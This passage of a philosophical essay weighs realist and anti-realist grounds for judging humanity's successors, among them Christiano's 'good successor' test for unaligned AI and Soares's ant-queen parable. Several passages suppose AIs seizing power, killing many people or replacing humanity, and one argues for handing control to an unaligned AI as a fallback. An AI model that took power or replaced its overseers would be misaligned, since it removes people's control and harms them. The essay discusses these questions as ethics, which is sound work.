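Some people accept all these doubts and still act as if there is a moral truth. They reason that if there is none, nothing matters, so they lose nothing by acting this way. The young Yudkowsky's argument began with the same step, which can work even for someone who thinks realism is very unlikely.

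Suppose Ingrid tells a powerful AI to do only what is objectively right. It reports a 1% chance that anything is objectively right, and she tells it to act on the assumption that something is. She is ignoring the other 99%, in which people still fall ill and love their children. If she would go on caring about her own children after learning that moral realism was false, she doesn't really believe that nothing would matter in that case.

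The 1% doesn't determine what the machine should do, either. Ingrid wants it to disregard human opinion, which might be biased, so it can't rule out that the moral truth is about the symmetry of crystals. She will probably object that morality must have something to do with conscious beings. That is sensible, but it relies on her own judgment, which she could have relied on in the other 99% of cases too.

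It is easier to defend a more modest bet, which is to avoid irreversible decisions for a while and keep studying the question. Carlsmith wants roughly this, so that we can notice and respond if some kind of realism is true. It may cause some delay, but it doesn't require anyone to stop caring about everything else.

### The successors and the moral truth

If realism is true, there may be a fact about whether the changed humans have lost something by no longer grieving, in which case one of the two Martas is mistaken. Either Marta could know everything about these descendants' lives and still miss the moral fact. The descendants have had a thousand years longer to find it. But if Hanson is right, their values changed because some ways of life spread and others died out, and the moral truth need not have affected which ones spread. Neither their confidence nor our horror is very good evidence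 about whether they have lost something.

The alien traders could be morally far better than us. If all three of Häggström's claims are true and the traders are intelligent enough, their projects are what anyone ought to be doing, even though we can't understand them. If the third claim is false, the traders may know what is right but prefer to do something else. We can't tell which is the case from the fact that they keep contracts, because that is also good business. We would have better evidence that their projects are right if several kinds of mind, built separately and with no reason to please one another, all took up the same strange projects.

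If the three claims are true, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would eventually learn what is right and change its goal, unless the moral truth happened to favour paperclips, which Häggström considers unlikely. So if we found such a machine still making paperclips after a million years of thought, we could conclude that at least one of the claims was false. Perhaps a mind has to feel pain to understand why pain is bad, in which case a machine that couldn't feel pain could never learn the moral truth. Its universe might still be a terrible waste, even if nobody left in it could know that.

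## Anti-realism: whether we can still object to alien values

If there is no moral truth for our successors to find or miss, two conclusions seem to follow, and people often hold both even though they conflict. The first is that nothing about our successors could be bad, so we have nothing to object to. The second is that nobody's values are better than anybody else's, so we must tolerate whatever our successors want. The first undermines the second, because if nothing is bad, then intolerance isn't bad either.

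### Does it follow that nothing is bad?

Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* describes a mistake that makes the first conclusion tempting. Bertrand Russell had written gloomily about how small the earth is and how briefly humans will live on it. Williams thinks that people in this mood confuse failing a test of cosmic importance with there being no such test. If there is no test, human life hasn't failed it, and nothing overrules our view that human life matters.

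Of the main branches of anti-realism, error theory comes closest to supporting the conclusion that we can't object to alien values. To an error theorist, "a universe of paperclips would be bad" is false, but so is "a universe of paperclips would be morally fine". A parent who became an error theorist would still not want a machine to turn her daughter into paperclips, because that wish never depended on a theory about moral facts.

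She may have to drop some of her other objections. If she disliked the changed humans' marriages only because she thought they broke a moral law, she now has no reason to dislike them. She can also no longer say that the paperclip maximiser is making a moral mistake.

Under relativism the first conclusion is false. A universe of paperclips is bad by our standards, and for a relativist that is enough to make "it is bad" true when we say it. Some relativists would instead judge people by the standards of the society they belong to, so the changed humans do nothing wrong when they stop grieving, provided their society sees nothing wrong in it. These relativists can still say that an engineer who builds a paperclip maximiser today is acting wrongly, because the engineer belongs to our society.

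For an expressivist, someone who says "nothing is bad" is expressing that she disapproves of nothing, which is a strange attitude and not one that anti-realism requires. An expressivist can even say that a universe of paperclips would be bad though nobody would be there to mind, because she is expressing her present disapproval of that future.

A realist will feel that something is missing here. The blogger nostalgebraist illustrates this with a soldier who admits that he would be waving a different flag if he had been born elsewhere, but goes off to kill for his own anyway. The soldier can't give the enemy any reason to change sides, and he wishes he were allowed to give up his flag. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, a convinced anti-realist accepts most of the comparison but is baffled by the soldier's wish, since nobody wants to give up what they care about most. This anti-realist would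 have valued suffering if born a sadist, but wasn't, and is content to oppose it.

That seems right about suffering, but the soldier is disturbing because he kills people much like himself for a flag. We object to this because we care about those people more than about flags, and an anti-realist can still object on the same grounds.

### Does it follow that we must tolerate everything?

Anti-realism doesn't support the "must" in the second conclusion, because it gives no reason against conquest. The motive for drawing that conclusion is still respectable, since people who were sure of the moral truth have often forced it on others, and anti-realism removes that excuse for conquest.

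"We must tolerate every value" is a moral claim, so an error theorist must call it false, like all other moral claims. For a relativist, it is true only by standards that include such a duty. Most people's standards now include tolerance of foreign food and religions but not of torture, and a nation of conquerors may tolerate neither. Relativism therefore leaves each society's standards of tolerance as they were. An expressivist who says we must be tolerant is expressing approval of tolerance, but that approval doesn't come from her theory of what moral words do.

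Tolerating everything is also hard to carry out. Suppose one group of successors wants to exterminate another. Someone who respects both groups' values equally has no basis for stopping the attack or for preferring a tolerant future to an intolerant one. To protect the second group, she has to care about something besides tolerance, such as its members' lives.

If we grant anti-realism, how someone judges a successor depends on what they care about. Leila could care most about her own kind and the things she already has, about conscious experience wherever it occurs, or about whether successors will be kind.

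### Siding with our own kind

If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent they are. Williams thinks we can favor humans in this way without believing that they are important to the universe. They are more important to us, which he finds unsurprising because we are the ones discussing the question.

The philosopher Peter Singer calls this attitude speciesism and compares it to racism. Williams thinks the two differ because racists made up reasons when challenged to justify themselves, such as that the other race was stupid, whereas "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. We could try to support it by appealing to something else, perhaps language or culture, but Williams asks why these should be better than the astonishing variety of insects. Our best answer is that we value language and culture,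 and we value being human too. Williams thinks Singer's preference for rational, self-aware beings is no better justified.

*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, raises a serious objection by asking which group loyalties are acceptable and why loyalty to humans should need no justification. Loyalty to one's children seems admirable and loyalty to one's race doesn't, but "they are one of us" could be used to defend both. Williams knew about the lies and violence that go with group loyalty, and he offers no rule for telling the good kinds from the bad. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends him with the weaker claim that being human can count morally without always counting most. Grau finds the arguments against factory farming convincing.

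Williams ends with a case about aliens. The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), a report on a lecture he gave on the subject, notes that science fiction often makes human solidarity easy to justify by imagining horrific creatures who want to wipe us out. The aliens in Williams's case are instead wiser and better than we are, and they conclude that the universe would improve if they removed either our prejudices or us. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

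Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right, even in the far-fetched case where this required removing our species. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu says people may resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether someone who rejects loyalty to humanity could have a moral reason to resist. Grau also points out that the hard case is one where the aliens kill nobody and painlessly remove some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams compares resistance in such a case to a small people resisting being absorbed by a larger one.

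It isn't obvious who belongs to our kind, however. Savulescu imagines learning that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. Hardly anyone would care much, and he concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being was never about chemistry, and that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human. If he is right, partiality might also cover human minds running on computers. It would probably not cover a mind that engineers built from scratch, though people who had lived beside such minds for centuries might think otherwise.

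### Keeping what already exists

Partiality can be based on something other than species. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes three grounds for this bias: particular people may have a special relation to the thing, the thing may be valuable as the particular thing it is, and there is some reason to accept parts of the world as given rather than try to improve everything. The review adds that the bias isn't absolute.

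Suppose a village chapel is worth 10 and a developer could replace it with a concert hall worth 12. Someone who wants as much value as possible will build the hall. If Cohen's bias adds 5 points to whatever already exists, the villagers should keep the chapel, but they should still give it up for a hospital worth 30.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge actions by how good the results are, can explain many such cases without the bias. They can count the chapel's history as part of its value. If the history adds 4 to the chapel's original 10, the chapel is worth 14 and they will keep it too.

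Suppose that demolishing the chapel would make room for two new ones, and that in three hundred years each will be as old and well loved as the chapel is now. If future history counts equally, the consequentialist should demolish it. Cohen's conservative has a reason not to, because she values this particular chapel, not chapels in general. Sass concedes that many people may feel a stronger reason to preserve historic things than to create more of them.

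Better minds might offer to take humanity's place in much the same way and promise a richer history than ours. Cohen's bias gives us a reason to decline even if we find nothing wrong with them. But it protects less over a thousand years than it seems to, because everyone now alive will be dead by then anyway, and only longer-lived things, such as a language or the species itself, could still be there to preserve. Once the alien traders exist, they are also existing things of value, and a conservative would have a reason to protect them from us.

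### Caring about any mind that feels

Pain hurts whoever has it, so it seems arbitrary to care about pain in a human but not in a machine. Someone who cares about conscious experience in general doesn't object to successors just because they are alien. She wants to know whether they are conscious and whether their lives are good for them.

Singer would add up the pleasures and pains of everyone affected, as an impartial observer might. Williams argues that an observer who really took on all the world's suffering would be living in a nightmare, and would want to annihilate the planet to end it. Singer and Savulescu reply that their observer would also count happiness. Grau defends Williams with the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha refuses to create a happy world if its happiness depends on torturing one child to death. Grau thinks added pleasures would be little consolation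 to a sane observer.

The objection is about what the observer would feel, but a hospital manager can count a thousand patients' pain equally when she sets the budget without feeling any of it. Williams makes a better point when he says that counting everyone equally is itself something that some humans value, and that nothing independent of human values makes it correct. Leila can accept this and still count everyone equally.

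Uncertainty about which minds are conscious is a more practical problem. If AI successors were only 70% likely to be conscious, but there were twice as many of them as humans and their lives were equally good, they would still have more expected value, with 1.4 expected conscious lives for each human one. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that effective altruists tend to expect little value from AIs that don't share human preferences because they picture a paperclip maximiser. If these AIs were conscious and numerous, a person who cared only about experience might have no reason to prefer our descendants to them.

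### Christiano's simulated civilisations

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. He calls an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor is worth more than 90.

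Christiano thinks compassionate people are likely to confuse whether an AI is the kind of thing we ought to treat well with whether we should be glad to see its desires satisfied. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on his post, calls these two properties moral patienthood and moral desirability. For the long run, Christiano cares mostly about the second. A conscious machine that filled a galaxy with unconscious machinery would use up a hundred billion stars and add only one mind's experiences to the universe.

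He also distrusts the comparison between AIs and children. He says it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit. Its makers could design it to seem more lovable than any human, and anyone who objected to it would look like a monster.

Still, he argues from the golden rule that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He wouldn't want the people of Earth to cheat the people of Alpha Centauri. We have power over the AIs we might build only because we got here first. If they were as likely to be decent as any other civilisation, a good cosmic citizen might hand control to them rather than risk leaving the universe empty.

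To make this precise, he imagines a way of building an AI that he admits is impractical and "completely insane". We simulate an Earth and restart it until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. Then we show its people the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap planets, and none would have to take the 10% risk of extinction.

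But selfish civilisations would accept other people's planets without giving up their own, so Christiano adds a test. We watch the simulated people and let them out only if they would hand over their own world in the same way, to a civilisation that passes the same test. Suppose there are 100 civilisations, of which half are nice in this sense and half always gamble on their own AI. With these invented figures, and ignoring later risks, the worlds end up as follows.

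| What the nice civilisations do | Worlds run by nice civilisations | Worlds run by selfish ones | Empty worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble on building an aligned AI | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Hand over to any simulated civilisation | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Hand over only to nice ones | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Nice civilisations fare best when they are generous only to those that pass a test, and worst when they are generous to everyone. Christiano adds that we might be one of the simulated civilisations ourselves, with somebody watching to see how we decide.

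One reader objected that an exact simulation must use less computing power than the civilisation running it, so we would need to predict how larger civilisations behave, and we know very little about alien societies. Another thought Christiano had assumed his conclusion. If we hand over the world because we expect the newcomers to be decent, then their values agree with ours, at least on what matters most. This second objection seems fair, and Christiano could accept it. His nice civilisation is unaligned in his sense because it isn't trying to do what we want, but he chose it for a value he holds himself.

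He would still much prefer an aligned AI, because it would give us time to think before doing anything irreversible, but he regarded good successors as a plausible Plan B. If forced to guess, he would expect this route to recover about 25% of the value we lose by building an unaligned AI, though more thought could change that estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

### The ant queen and the value of kindness

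Nate Soares is less hopeful about Plan B, though he wants much the same future. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) he says he would count it as a win if strange minds filled the universe and had fun in ways he could hardly understand. But he expects AI to lead to a universe with no fun in it.

In his parable, humans reach the stars and meet an ant queen's horde. Her drones explain politely that they would love to kill everyone and lay eggs in the corpses, but the humans are too strong, so they will trade instead. The humans ask whether the queen is sentient. She is, but the drones can't see why this matters. When the humans say that surely all sentient beings respect one another, the drones reply, "that's a you thing".

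Soares grants that wanting every mind to flourish is a broader value than liking vanilla ice cream. But a broad value is no more likely than a narrow one to arise in a machine by itself. Even if we wish the ant queen well, she will not wish us well in return. If we want our successors to share our concern for other minds, somebody has to build that concern into them.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects sympathy to arrive with intelligence. It doesn't refute Christiano, whose test is meant to find out whether sympathy is there. The two differ more about forecasts. A commenter on *Response to nostalgebraist* thinks that AIs that seized power would probably leave some humans alive, partly because they might be at least slightly kind, but that over a billion people could well die. Such slight kindness would matter enormously to the survivors but might have little effect on what happened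 to the other galaxies.

The *Response* makes kindness itself the standard, and holds that a future of AIs would be bad if they didn't value something like friendship or compassion for its own sake. It admits that this is a moral claim and can't be proved. Cooperation alone doesn't meet the standard. Companies cooperate through contracts, audits and reputation, without any affection for each other, and some sociopaths have brilliant careers. So a society of AIs could be peaceful and productive without any friendship in it, and the AIs might betray us as soon as it benefited them.

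The author thinks we can demand that friendship last without dictating to the future as C. S. Lewis's conditioners do, because our ancestors as far back as the Pleistocene would have wanted the same. They probably would have. But if Hanson is right about them, they would also have wanted us to keep their gods, so their agreement can't be what makes the demand acceptable.

Someone who cares mainly about experience may object that the demand is still too human. She would think it a splendid future if solitary minds were each blissfully absorbed in composing music that no other mind would ever hear, and never harmed one another or felt lonely. By the standard in *Response*, that future is bad, and no further fact about the composers will settle the disagreement.

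### Realists with the same commitments

Realists can hold any of these commitments too. Savulescu believes that we have reasons to care about suffering regardless of what we want, and he uses this against Williams. Grau replies that if such reasons exist, some of them could be reasons for humans to care about humanity, just as a parent may have a special reason to care about her own child. A realist could also believe that any mind without compassion lacks something it ought to have.

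Suppose Nadia and Erik are both realists when Williams's wise aliens arrive. Nadia believes it is a moral truth that everyone owes loyalty to their own species, so she joins the resistance. Oddly, she must also think the aliens are right to side with each other. Erik believes it is a moral truth that only the quality of experience counts, so he will help the aliens if he trusts their calculations. Leila is an error theorist and believes there are no moral truths, but if she cares most about her own kind, she will join Nadia. Another error theorist who cares only about the quality of experience will side with Erik.

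### Four verdicts on each successor

Loyalty to one's own kind and attachment to what exists come apart often enough to need separate rows.

| What the judge cares about | Changed humans | Alien traders | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our own kind | Acceptable, since they are still our people | Good neighbours but the wrong heirs | Resist it |
| Things that already exist | A loss wherever they have let something valuable go | Don't let them replace us, but protect them once they exist | Resist it |
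| Any conscious being | Good if their lives go well | Good if their lives go well, and possibly better than ours | Almost worthless |
| Kindness | Good if they still care about one another | Keeping contracts isn't enough | Bad |

Someone partial to her own kind will look most favourably on the changed humans, which is a little surprising, since partiality sounds like the narrowest of the four. She can be loyal to descendants whose opinions appal her, as people are to their relatives. Someone with Cohen's bias will mind more that they have stopped grieving, even if they are happier for it. For someone who cares about kindness, the judgment depends on whether they stopped grieving because they had stopped loving one another.

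People disagree most about **the alien traders**. Their honesty shows only that they cooperate. If they also cared about one another, and about us when we had nothing to sell, the last row would become much more favourable, and they might pass Christiano's test. The first row would not change, because a person can be loyal to her family without thinking her neighbours are worse.

The paperclip maximiser fails in every row, and somebody who cares about experience also has to check whether it would create suffering. The machine itself feels nothing, but if it found that workers able to suffer made paperclips faster, it might create trillions of them, and its universe would then be far worse than an empty one. People don't quite agree even about this machine. One reader of Christiano's post thought it would be very bad to be killed, but could still be happy that humanity had left a permanent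 mark on the universe in paperclips. He doubted that the values of our biological descendants in a million years would seem any less ridiculous to him. Leila can't tell him that he has overlooked a moral fact, but she can still try to stop anyone from building the machine.
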